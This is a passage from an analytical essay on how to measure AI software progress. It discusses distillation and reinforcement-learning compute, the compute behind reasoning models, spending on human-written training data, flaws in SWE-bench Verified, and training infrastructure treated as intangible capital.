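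|---|---|---|
| Teacher's cost ignored | 0.03 | 33× |
| 100 | 0.04 | 25× |
| 10 | 0.13 | 8× |
| 1 | 1.03 | none |

Which row to use depends on the question. The 33× figure is relevant to a company that has trained the teacher anyway and wants to know how much computation another small model will take. An estimate of how much computation the world needs to reach a capability for the first time should include all of the teacher's computation.

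Ho adds that distillation does not by itself produce models better than the best existing ones. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a laboratory can use distillation to reproduce the best existing model with less compute, but not to get a better model from another 10²⁵ operations. Effective compute is usually interpreted to mean that a method that needs less compute to reach a given capability can also reach a higher capability with the same compute. That interpretation therefore fails for distilled models. Distillation matters most for estimates of how quickly others can catch up, such as Scher's. It may also have contributed to progress at the frontier, since Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

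Distillation can add to the residual year after year. When a developer first adopts it, the small models improve suddenly. They can then keep improving as their teachers do, partly because developers use more compute on the teachers. An estimator who counts only the students' compute will attribute some of the resulting improvement to better software.

Machine-written training text raises the same problem, and generating it also takes compute. By the rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter of the model that writes it (the teacher), and training on that token takes six per parameter of the model being trained (the student). A teacher three times the student's size therefore uses as much compute to generate a token as the student uses to train on it, and a teacher ten times the size uses more than three times as much. A count based on the student's parameters and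 tokens omits all of the teacher's compute. Training several students on the same text, or one student on it several times, reduces the generation compute per use.

The teacher model can also belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude in a distillation campaign. An account of MiniMax's own training compute would leave out the compute Anthropic used to train Claude.

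### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers have to buy or build the tasks, and generating the attempts takes a great deal of computing. Reflection trained Beam this way for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and generated over 100 million attempts. That is about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for the initial run. The figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations calculated earlier doesn't include any of this reinforcement learning.

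The number of operations is much harder to estimate than the chip time. Writing an answer one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so utilization is lower than in ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix. For Beam, the full range of 1% to 20% would give estimates from a sixth of the initial run's operations to more than three times that run's total.

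Reinforcement learning's share of computation varies widely among smaller projects. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapts existing models to Cantonese, the main stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the continued pre-training and other post-training combined. Generating answers took 81% of the time in a typical training step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), by contrast, the reinforcement-learning run behind the released model took 763 of about 53,000 recorded chip-hours, or 1.4%.

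Too little data on leading models is public to subtract this compute from the residual. Ho says none of the main estimates of software progress fully captures post-training for this reason. The gap has become more serious since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Since then, the highest score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. How much of the faster rise came from better methods and how much from additional compute is unknown.

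### The tenfold gain from reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to express the first reasoning models' advantage as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted a curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and of the same order on two sets of mathematics problems. Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

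These early models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the ones they were based on, so subtracting the extra would barely change the result. The larger omission is the compute a model uses to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasons at length as when it doesn't. Because the same model can work either way, Epoch AI could separate the effects of training and longer answers, and it found that they contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is 10×, each contributes roughly 3×. About half of the gain on that scale therefore depends on using more compute for every question, which training compute doesn't include.

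To make the estimate, Epoch AI also had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from and assume that pre-training methods did not improve along the curve. If they did improve, some of the improvement attributed to extra compute came from better methods. GPT-4o would then have needed even more compute to catch up, so the true gain would be larger. The gain also depends on the task. With the longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

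A 10× gain from a new kind of training is also a one-time gain, not a yearly rate. Developers can keep improving the method, but part of the later progress came from doing more of this training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories were increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months in 2025. The small amount of extra training compute in the first reasoning models is therefore a poor guide to how much their successors used.

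### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. But GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Before reasoning models, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models let them cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million, cutting the total about ninefold.

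In principle, OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked time, training tasks and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Counting only the final runs makes GPT-5 look like an enormous rise in efficiency, since it is a better model trained with less compute. But OpenAI may have learned how to train a good model with a smaller final run partly by spending more on research.

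Comparisons between companies can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. Ho uses this case to show how fitting a trend to a few models can go wrong. Comparing uncertain compute estimates for two companies' models gives very little information about how much methods improved in the month between the releases.

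### Experiments and failed runs

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. News reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and a $1 billion yearly charge for research computing bought over several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread that cost over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing, which brought the total for research and development to $5 billion. The final training runs of released models came to about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges implies a cost of about $400 million.

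Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final runs at 9.6% of its research and development spending on computing. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over four years, the share would be closer to 7%. They found 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers, using documents from the companies' stock market listings. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving the whole Hailuo family out of the final runs would lower MiniMax's share to 12.2%.

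These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle while researchers debug code or wait between experiments, whereas a laboratory tries to keep a final run going without a break. The remaining 90% of OpenAI's spending also included synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments.

Experiments count as research effort, so they matter for research productivity but not for software progress. Anyone who used the compute of final training runs as a proxy for research compute would have recorded a fall between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, when OpenAI's research and development spending was rising by about 80%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's total computing budget, which also covers serving users, includes a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, roughly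 three times the 2025 figure.

Failed attempts at the final run are harder to classify. The Cantonese project used 1,697 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 2,472 (46% more) with failed attempts included. The chip-hours published for the Indian model leave out tests, discarded runs and retries. A failure that taught the developers something reusable resembles an experiment, while time lost to a machine breakdown is part of training the model, and anyone repeating the run should expect similar losses. A count of parameters and tokens leaves out both kinds of failure, so a laboratory that learns to avoid them will save money without any change in its measured software progress.

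## Human feedback, expert-written tasks and evaluation tools

A complete count of operations would still leave out the work of people who write the answers, problems and grading rules that a model learns from. This work adds very little to training compute, but suppliers now sell billions of dollars' worth of it a year, and in one well-known case it improved a model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. There is hardly any evidence on how much current models would improve with more of this work, so its contribution to the residual could be small or large.

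### How people's work enters training

Paid human judgement takes five main forms.

| Form | What people produce | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | A good answer to a request | The model learns to imitate it |
| Preference ratings | A ranking of several answers from a model | A second model learns to predict the rankings, then scores new answers |
| Expert-written problems | A hard question with a checkable answer or a marking scheme | The model practises, and a grader rewards good attempts |
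| Recorded trajectories | Every step a person took to complete a task, such as a web search | The model learns to imitate the steps |
| Training environments | A working copy of some software, with tasks and a grader | The model practises by using the software |

Human work of this kind adds almost nothing to a count of training operations. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI taught to answer questions with a web browser, people recorded 6,209 browsing sessions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a session averaged 800 tokens and that the model was trained on the full set two to five times. The total is 10 to 25 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in GPT-3's initial training. The sessions therefore added roughly 0.01% to the training compute, a figure that does not reflect the cost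 of recording them.

Problems and environments show up even less in counts of inputs. A person writes a problem once and the model attempts it many times, so a count that covers reinforcement learning includes the attempts but not the work of writing the problem. The count would be the same whether a student spent ten minutes on that work or a surgeon spent a day.

Rating models' answers has become more specialised. Contractors used to rate ordinary chatbot answers, but as *Feeding the machine* points out, only someone with medical training can judge medical advice. Some suppliers hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade answers, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. The environments in which AI systems practise can take years to build. The start-up Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business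 applications, according to Brendan Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Foody runs Mercor, the data supplier that bought Deeptune in 2026.

### What 40 contractors did for GPT-3

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and it often did not follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to change this. The resulting models are called InstructGPT.

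Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For 33,000 requests, contractors ranked several model answers, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 unlabelled requests then made GPT-3 more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. If each of the 46,000 labelled requests took half an hour, the labelling would have taken 23,000 hours, or about 14 full-time weeks per contractor.

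People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, on the kind of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model had used about 135 times as much compute in its initial training. For a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, training on example answers written by people took 0.1% as much compute as GPT-3's initial training, and reinforcement learning took 1.6%.

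Training on free data instead worked much less well. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks rephrased as instructions. People preferred these versions 27% and 30% of the time over one trained only to imitate the contractors' answers.

The factor of 135 applies only to following instructions, which GPT-3 had not been trained to do. Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, although mixing in some of the original training text reversed much of the decline. An analyst who measured progress with those tests would have found no benefit from the contractors' work.

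The gain also can't have inflated the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, because that estimate covers only pre-training. But according to Epoch AI, the main estimates from 2025 include some post-training gains.

### Gains from single methods

Davidson and colleagues collected published results for methods that improve a model after its initial training and converted the improvements into compute-equivalent gains. Most gains were above 5× and many were above 20×. Epoch AI summarises the usual range for a single method as 5× to 30×. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, but Davidson and colleagues did not estimate the cost of human labour, which varies enormously between methods.

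| Method | What people supplied | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Worked answers and rankings | Over 3,900× for following instructions, over 130× on some other language tests, none on many |
| WebGPT | Recorded browsing sessions | Over 13× on questions that need long answers |
| Learning from a larger model | Nothing new, since the larger model wrote the explanations | About 10× on a range of tests |
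| Asking the model to reason step by step | A few examples in the request | Over 9× on many tests |

The last two methods needed almost no human work, so the range of 5× to 30× can't be used to estimate what such work contributes. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own and have limited confidence in any single figure. When they repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller.

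The WebGPT results allow a rough estimate of the effect of more human work. Using eight times as many recorded sessions improved the answers more than enlarging the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters, which took about 13 times as much compute. Eight is three doublings and 13 is about 3.7, so each doubling of the sessions improved the answers at least as much as 1.2 doublings of compute. In the terms used earlier, human work had a relative elasticity of about 1.2. This is probably too high for human work in general. It comes from a single task and a few thousand sessions, and the larger models trained on no more text than the smaller ones, which uses extra compute inefficiently.

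Later measurements don't separate out human work either. Epoch AI lists only two for post-training: the roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year, for which the company gives no reasoning.

### What developers pay

Most spending figures come from suppliers and vary in reliability. AllMind AI's *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* summarises a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) compares the same two suppliers. The Information obtained financial documents from Mercor, and 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026) describes them in Chinese.

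Other figures come from chief executives whose companies were seeking money or had just raised it. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cites a post by Foody of Mercor, and Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* draws on an interview with Alex Ratner of Snorkel AI. Both executives give annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year.

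| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | 2024 | Press reports (AllMind AI, TBPN Digest) |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Press report (TBPN Digest) |
| Mercor | $614 million, 91% of it from developers of foundation models | First half of 2026 | Press report on company documents (茄子) |
| Mercor | $2 billion annualised, up from $1 billion four months earlier | Mid-2026 | Company statement (Outlook Business) |
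| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million annualised, up from about $20 million a year earlier | September 2026 | Company statement (Reuters) |

The two Mercor figures are compatible, because a company that doubles its sales within a few months earns much less over the half-year than it would have at its latest monthly rate. According to the Chinese account, revenue also rose 70% from a year earlier, and Mercor earned more in those six months than in all of 2025. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because both can be true only if revenue fell in the second half of 2025.

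The latest figures for each supplier total about $4.2 billion, though they come from different years. The founder of Micro1, a competitor, has an obvious interest in a high estimate. He puts the whole market at $10 to $15 billion and expects it to reach nearly $100 billion within two years, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*.

Even less is public about the buyers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend "in the billions" on data, including training environments. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.3 billion covered data, salaries and everything else, so it is a loose upper limit on what Anthropic paid for human feedback and expert-written tasks.

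### Why spending is not yet a quantity

These figures don't show how much work developers bought. TBPN Digest reports that Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale. A developer that moved its orders to Surge and paid three times the price may have got much better data, or the same data.

Some developers changed suppliers. OpenAI, for example, stopped using Scale after its competitor Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Some of the growth at Surge and Mercor may therefore have come from orders that Scale lost, rather than from an increase in total orders.

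Contractor headcounts are also a poor measure of how much work experts do. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider, says that Mercor paid over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, some of whom earned $100 an hour. That averages about $50 a day per contractor, or half an hour's work at $100 an hour. Mercor's CEO, Brendan Foody, now claims a network of more than five million experts. By July, Mercor was reportedly paying contractors over $4 million a day, which would average about 80 cents per expert across a network of five million.

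The supplier's margin changes too. According to the documents, Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027. If the rest goes to contractors, a dollar of spending bought 73 cents' worth of work in 2025 and would buy 54 cents' worth in 2027. A developer that kept its budget constant would get about a quarter less work, even if hourly rates stayed the same.

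An analyst could count hours instead, but an hour's work doesn't always produce the same amount of useful data. Ratner says that Snorkel sells finished data products rather than labour and that AI does much of the checking. If so, an expert's hour may now yield more data than it did a year ago.

Converting spending on human data into a quantity would require a price index that tracks comparable tasks over time, like the ones government statisticians built for computers. No such index exists for human data, and one would be hard to build because developers ask for harder tasks once models can do the old ones.

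### Whether the spending is too small to matter

Spending on human work looks small next to spending on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Mercor's sales to all developers of foundation models were about $560 million in the same six months, or 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure.

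But that bill also covers experiments and serving customers, whereas estimates of software progress include only the compute used to train the model. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on human data could therefore spend more on that data than on final training runs, which cost OpenAI an estimated $500 million in 2024. The comparison is rough because some of the data is used in experiments and a good dataset can be used for several models.

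In InstructGPT, a small expense on human feedback had a very large effect, but that effect came from the first few thousand hours. Growth in the residual depends on the value of each further increase, so the result does not answer the objection. If laboratories minimise their costs and can buy as much human work as they like, its small share of their spending implies that buying more would have a small effect.

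The reply is stronger if good tasks are scarce, as they may have been when OpenAI developed GPT-5. When a laboratory can't find enough qualified people, another task may be worth far more than it costs, and the share of spending will understate its effect.

The calculation in the table shows how much uncertainty this leaves. It starts from Anson Ho's guess of 10× software progress a year because his figure covers post-training. The middle row assumes that the industry's purchases of human work doubled over a full year, whereas Mercor's revenue doubled in four months. The top row assumes the same spending but a 25% rise in prices. The bottom row assumes that the whole industry kept up Mercor's pace for a year, which is very unlikely.

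| Yearly growth in human work | Software progress if relative elasticity is 0.1 | Software progress if relative elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9.5× | 6.3× |
| 2× | 9.3× | 5.0× |
| 8× | 8.1× | 1.3× |

For a laboratory that chooses its budget well, an elasticity of 0.1 would fit spending ten cents on human work for every dollar of training compute, and an elasticity of 1 equal spending on both. Even an elasticity of 1 is below the estimate from WebGPT. The choice of elasticity matters more than the price correction, so an experiment that varied the amount of expert work while holding compute fixed would be more useful than better revenue figures.

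### How a better test saves compute

Laboratories also pay for ways to judge models. In reinforcement learning, a grader supplies the rewards, so its cost is part of training the model and affects software progress. The cost of a benchmark that helps researchers choose between experiments is part of research effort and affects research productivity. The same set of problems can be used both to train models and to choose between experiments.

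Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how well small-scale experiments identify the best training text. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave better results in small models also gave the higher average score on ten benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

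Ranking corpora by the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus for larger models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the smaller ones used 15% of the larger models' parameters and tokens, and about 2% of their compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute.

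A change in scoring made experiments with even less compute useful. Benchmark scores usually count correct answers, which gives little information about a small model that gets most questions wrong. Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which can rise well before that answer becomes the model's most likely choice. With such measures, results on five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, were over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the compute.

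Comparing 25 corpora at full size takes 25 full training runs. At 150 million parameters, the same comparison takes a little over half the compute of one full run. If each experiment uses only 0.01% of a full run's compute, all 25 together use 0.25% of one run. It is unknown whether such small experiments can also predict results for models much larger than 1 billion parameters.

The compute saved depends on the benchmark. Predictions for ARC-Easy were reliable with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly better than guessing until the team used partly trained models of the full size. A laboratory with only tests like BoolQ would have to run much larger experiments to make the same choices.

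Anyone can copy the technique of scoring by probability, so the saving from it is a real gain in research productivity. Public benchmarks are also free to use. But a laboratory that wants a reliable test of legal or medical work may have to pay specialists to write one. If the test lets the laboratory run smaller experiments, an estimate that counts only researchers and experimental compute will wrongly include the benefit of that purchase in research productivity.

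### The labour behind SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, shows how much work a dependable benchmark takes. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects and graded solutions with automated tests. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

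OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

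The two rounds took at least 5,925 individual reviews, about 12 per problem in the final set, not counting the second team's checks. Models had also seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original problems and solutions, in some cases word for word.

Flawed problems and memorized answers distort estimates of progress in opposite directions. A model that solved everything except the 82 flawed problems would score 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further improvement would barely raise scores, which makes the residual too small. Models that have memorized answers score higher than their ability warrants, which makes the residual too large.

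Similar flaws in a training environment could do more harm, because a grader that rejects correct programs also fails to reward the model for writing them. Developers who buy training tasks therefore also need to pay for careful checking.

AI developers also need to keep buying new tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement for an earlier benchmark. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

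## Engineering and infrastructure effort

Developers need a lot of software to train a large model, and accounts of AI progress leave most of it out. This software spreads the model over thousands of chips, supplies them with text and restarts the run when a machine breaks. Because it mostly lets developers use more compute, those accounts usually credit its benefits to compute. The software also lasts for years, so leaving it out can make researchers look less productive while a laboratory is building it and more productive once it is in use.

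### What keeps a large run going

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. The biggest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The optimizer needs roughly six times as much memory as the parameters, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters and the optimizer alone fill about 71 chips. Distributed-training software divides the model and the training text among the chips and schedules the data transfers between them.

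Other engineers write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a chip. They often fuse several operations into one kernel so that less data moves in and out of memory. Data pipelines have to deliver tokens fast enough to keep the chips busy. Experiment-tracking systems record which code, data and settings produced each result.

Much of this work happens while the model is training. Over three months, ByteDance's training platform recorded about 55,000 incidents that stopped or disturbed a job. In 17% of them, engineers had stopped the job themselves to change code or data. Wan and colleagues describe one ten-day job on 1,000 chips that consisted of 28 separate runs. Utilization rose as engineers added faster kernels and found better ways to divide the model.

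The chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so a single broken chip can stop all of them. Llama 3's initial training used 16,384 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training, so the average interruption lost less than 17 minutes.

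Slower recovery from interruptions would have made Llama 3's training run more expensive. Wan and colleagues mention a stalled job that took them over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Llama 3's run did about 2.5 hours of useful training between interruptions. If each interruption had stopped training for 1.5 hours, the chips would have done useful work 63% of the time, and the same training would have taken 78 days instead of 54. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra 24 days would have cost about $19 million.

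A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without any error message, which makes the fault harder to find than a crash. Because the chips combine their results, one wrong number can spoil the whole model. In one such case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines.

Larger clusters fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips at Meta. If the failure rate rose in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 16,000 chips would fail every half hour. Llama 3's training run failed much less often than that, although the two jobs may have run on different hardware. Even small clusters need spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training an open 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, and the team kept four of its 64 machines as spares.

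ByteDance has since run a job on 9,600 chips that was productive for 97% of a three-month period. When compute is measured in chip-hours, this improvement looks like better software, as higher utilization does.

### Making more compute usable

Patel and Han found that newer training recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, but they think this figure understates what model research achieved. They argue that its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As models and clusters grow, parameter updates can explode or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. Much research has gone into raising these limits. Patel and Han's examples include mixtures of experts, methods that stabilize training, and FlashAttention, a kernel that computes attention with much less memory traffic.

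A compute-equivalent gain measured in small models can miss this contribution entirely. Suppose an old recipe stops improving beyond 10²⁴ operations, while a new recipe gives the same results up to that point but keeps improving until 10²⁶. An experiment with 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget Patel and Han used, would show no gain (1×).

Now suppose the laboratory trains its next model with 10²⁶ operations. Training compute and effective compute both rise a hundredfold, so the account shows no software progress and attributes the whole improvement to compute. Without the new recipe, though, the extra compute would have been wasted. An experiment at 10²⁶ operations would show the difference between the recipes but couldn't express it as a single number, because the compute saving depends on which result has to be matched. The new recipe needs a hundredth of the compute to match the old recipe's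 best result, but the old recipe couldn't match the new one's result with any amount of compute.

The account correctly records the inputs that went into each model, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what would have happened without the research. Hulten made the same point about machinery that firms would never have bought without technical change. Unlike uncounted purchases of text, this error makes researchers look less productive than they are.

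Real limits are probably less abrupt. When training becomes unstable, engineers can return to an earlier copy of the model, skip the text that caused trouble and continue. An old recipe may therefore work at large scale but waste more and more compute. In that case, the newer recipe has a scale-dependent gain, an advantage that grows with the budget. The size of that gain is unclear. Patel and Han offer little direct evidence, though their version of GPT-3's recipe did become unstable on one corpus even at their small budgets. A proper test would require training a 2019 recipe at a modern budget, which would be very expensive and would produce a poor model.

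### Training software as capital

Economists use the term intangible capital for lasting assets without physical form, such as software, datasets and organizational know-how. Firms have usually recorded spending on them as a running cost, like electricity, even when the benefits last for years. Much as Abramovitz had, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel argued in *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth* (2006) that any use of resources that reduces consumption now to raise it later is an investment. By this rule, a laboratory is investing when it assigns engineers to a new training system, just as it is when it buys chips.

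Accountants have reasons for treating intangible assets differently from tangible ones. A firm often makes its own intangible assets, so no invoice shows what they are worth. Nobody can inspect last year's know-how to see how much of it remains, and many people can use the same piece of knowledge at once. Corrado and colleagues accept that these features make intangibles hard to measure, but deny that they affect whether the spending is an investment.

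Researchers estimated that American businesses invested about $1 trillion in intangibles in 1999, roughly as much as in buildings and equipment. Including these assets reduced estimated productivity growth between 1995 and 2003 from 1.42% to 1.08% a year. The result depends on how fast the assets lose value, and the researchers had little information about this. They assumed 33% a year for software that firms write for themselves, which leaves 30% of its value after three years, and 40% a year for investments in training and organization.

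Training software may become obsolete faster than that. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others update the model, and recovery systems for initial training don't handle this division well. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a new system that detects and repairs faults separately for each of these jobs. In an extreme test, it kept training productive 80% of the time, which its developers report as 20% better than ByteDance's system.

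Leaving out an asset of this kind makes measured productivity too low while the asset is being built and too high once it is in use. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this pattern, roughly the shape of a J, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argued that a new technology requires a lot of intangible investment before its benefits appear. While firms are making that investment, their measured output suffers because employees are doing work that isn't counted as output. Later the resulting assets raise output but aren't counted as input.

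Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers, each of whom makes one improvement to its models per year. In the second year, 40 of them build a new training system instead. The system then lasts two years and adds 20 improvements in each, for a total of 40, the same number those engineers would have made had they not built it.

| Year | Improvements to models | Value of system built | Services from system | Improvements per engineer | Productivity with the system counted |
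|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column counts the new system as output in year 2 and its services as input in years 3 and 4. In year 3, for instance, 100 engineers and 20 units of services produced 120 improvements. An analyst who counted only engineers would conclude that research productivity fell sharply in year 2 and doubled in year 3, although it never changed. If the system had instead added 30 improvements a year, productivity would have risen to 130 / 120, or about 1.08, but the analyst would have measured 1.3.

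The distortion can persist in a growing laboratory. Suppose the same laboratory doubles its staff every year and always has 40% of them building systems. Most of its systems are then not yet in full use, and measured productivity stays at 0.75. This level is too low, but the measured growth rate of zero is correct. If hiring then stops, the systems come into full use and measured productivity rises to 1.0 within two years. This looks like a one-third improvement in research productivity, although actual productivity has not changed.

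*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a smaller version of this delay. One team lost a good deal of training progress because each restart returned the model to an old saved copy. The team then improved its software to save copies more often and stop jobs cleanly. The benefit came a month later, when it lost much less progress training a model with 123 billion parameters.

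Evidence for the J-curve in whole economies is mixed. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, estimated uncounted investment from the stock market value of firms in five countries. They assumed that if a dollar of recorded software adds more than a dollar to a firm's market value, the difference reflects uncounted investment, such as staff training. They estimated that official methods had understated American productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, with much smaller errors in France, Germany, Britain and Japan.

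That estimate assumes investors value firms correctly, and market power or optimism could also raise share prices. Bounfour and colleagues also had to infer each firm's software from industry averages. Their correction raises productivity growth, whereas Corrado and colleagues' correction lowered it. Either result is possible because the correction adds new investment to output and accumulated assets to input. It tends to raise productivity growth when investment is growing faster than the assets already in use, and to lower it when the assets have caught up. Leaving out a laboratory's training software could therefore bias estimates of its research productivity in either direction.

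### Software that costs nothing to use

Laboratories also depend on software they neither write nor buy. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, is free, and so is FlashAttention. Cost shares therefore give such software a weight of zero, no matter how much a laboratory depends on it.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) treats a developer's own software and data as intangible capital but counts open-source software and shared data as productivity growth. This agrees with the test of scarce resources used earlier, because a laboratory can download open-source software or shared data without leaving less for anyone else.

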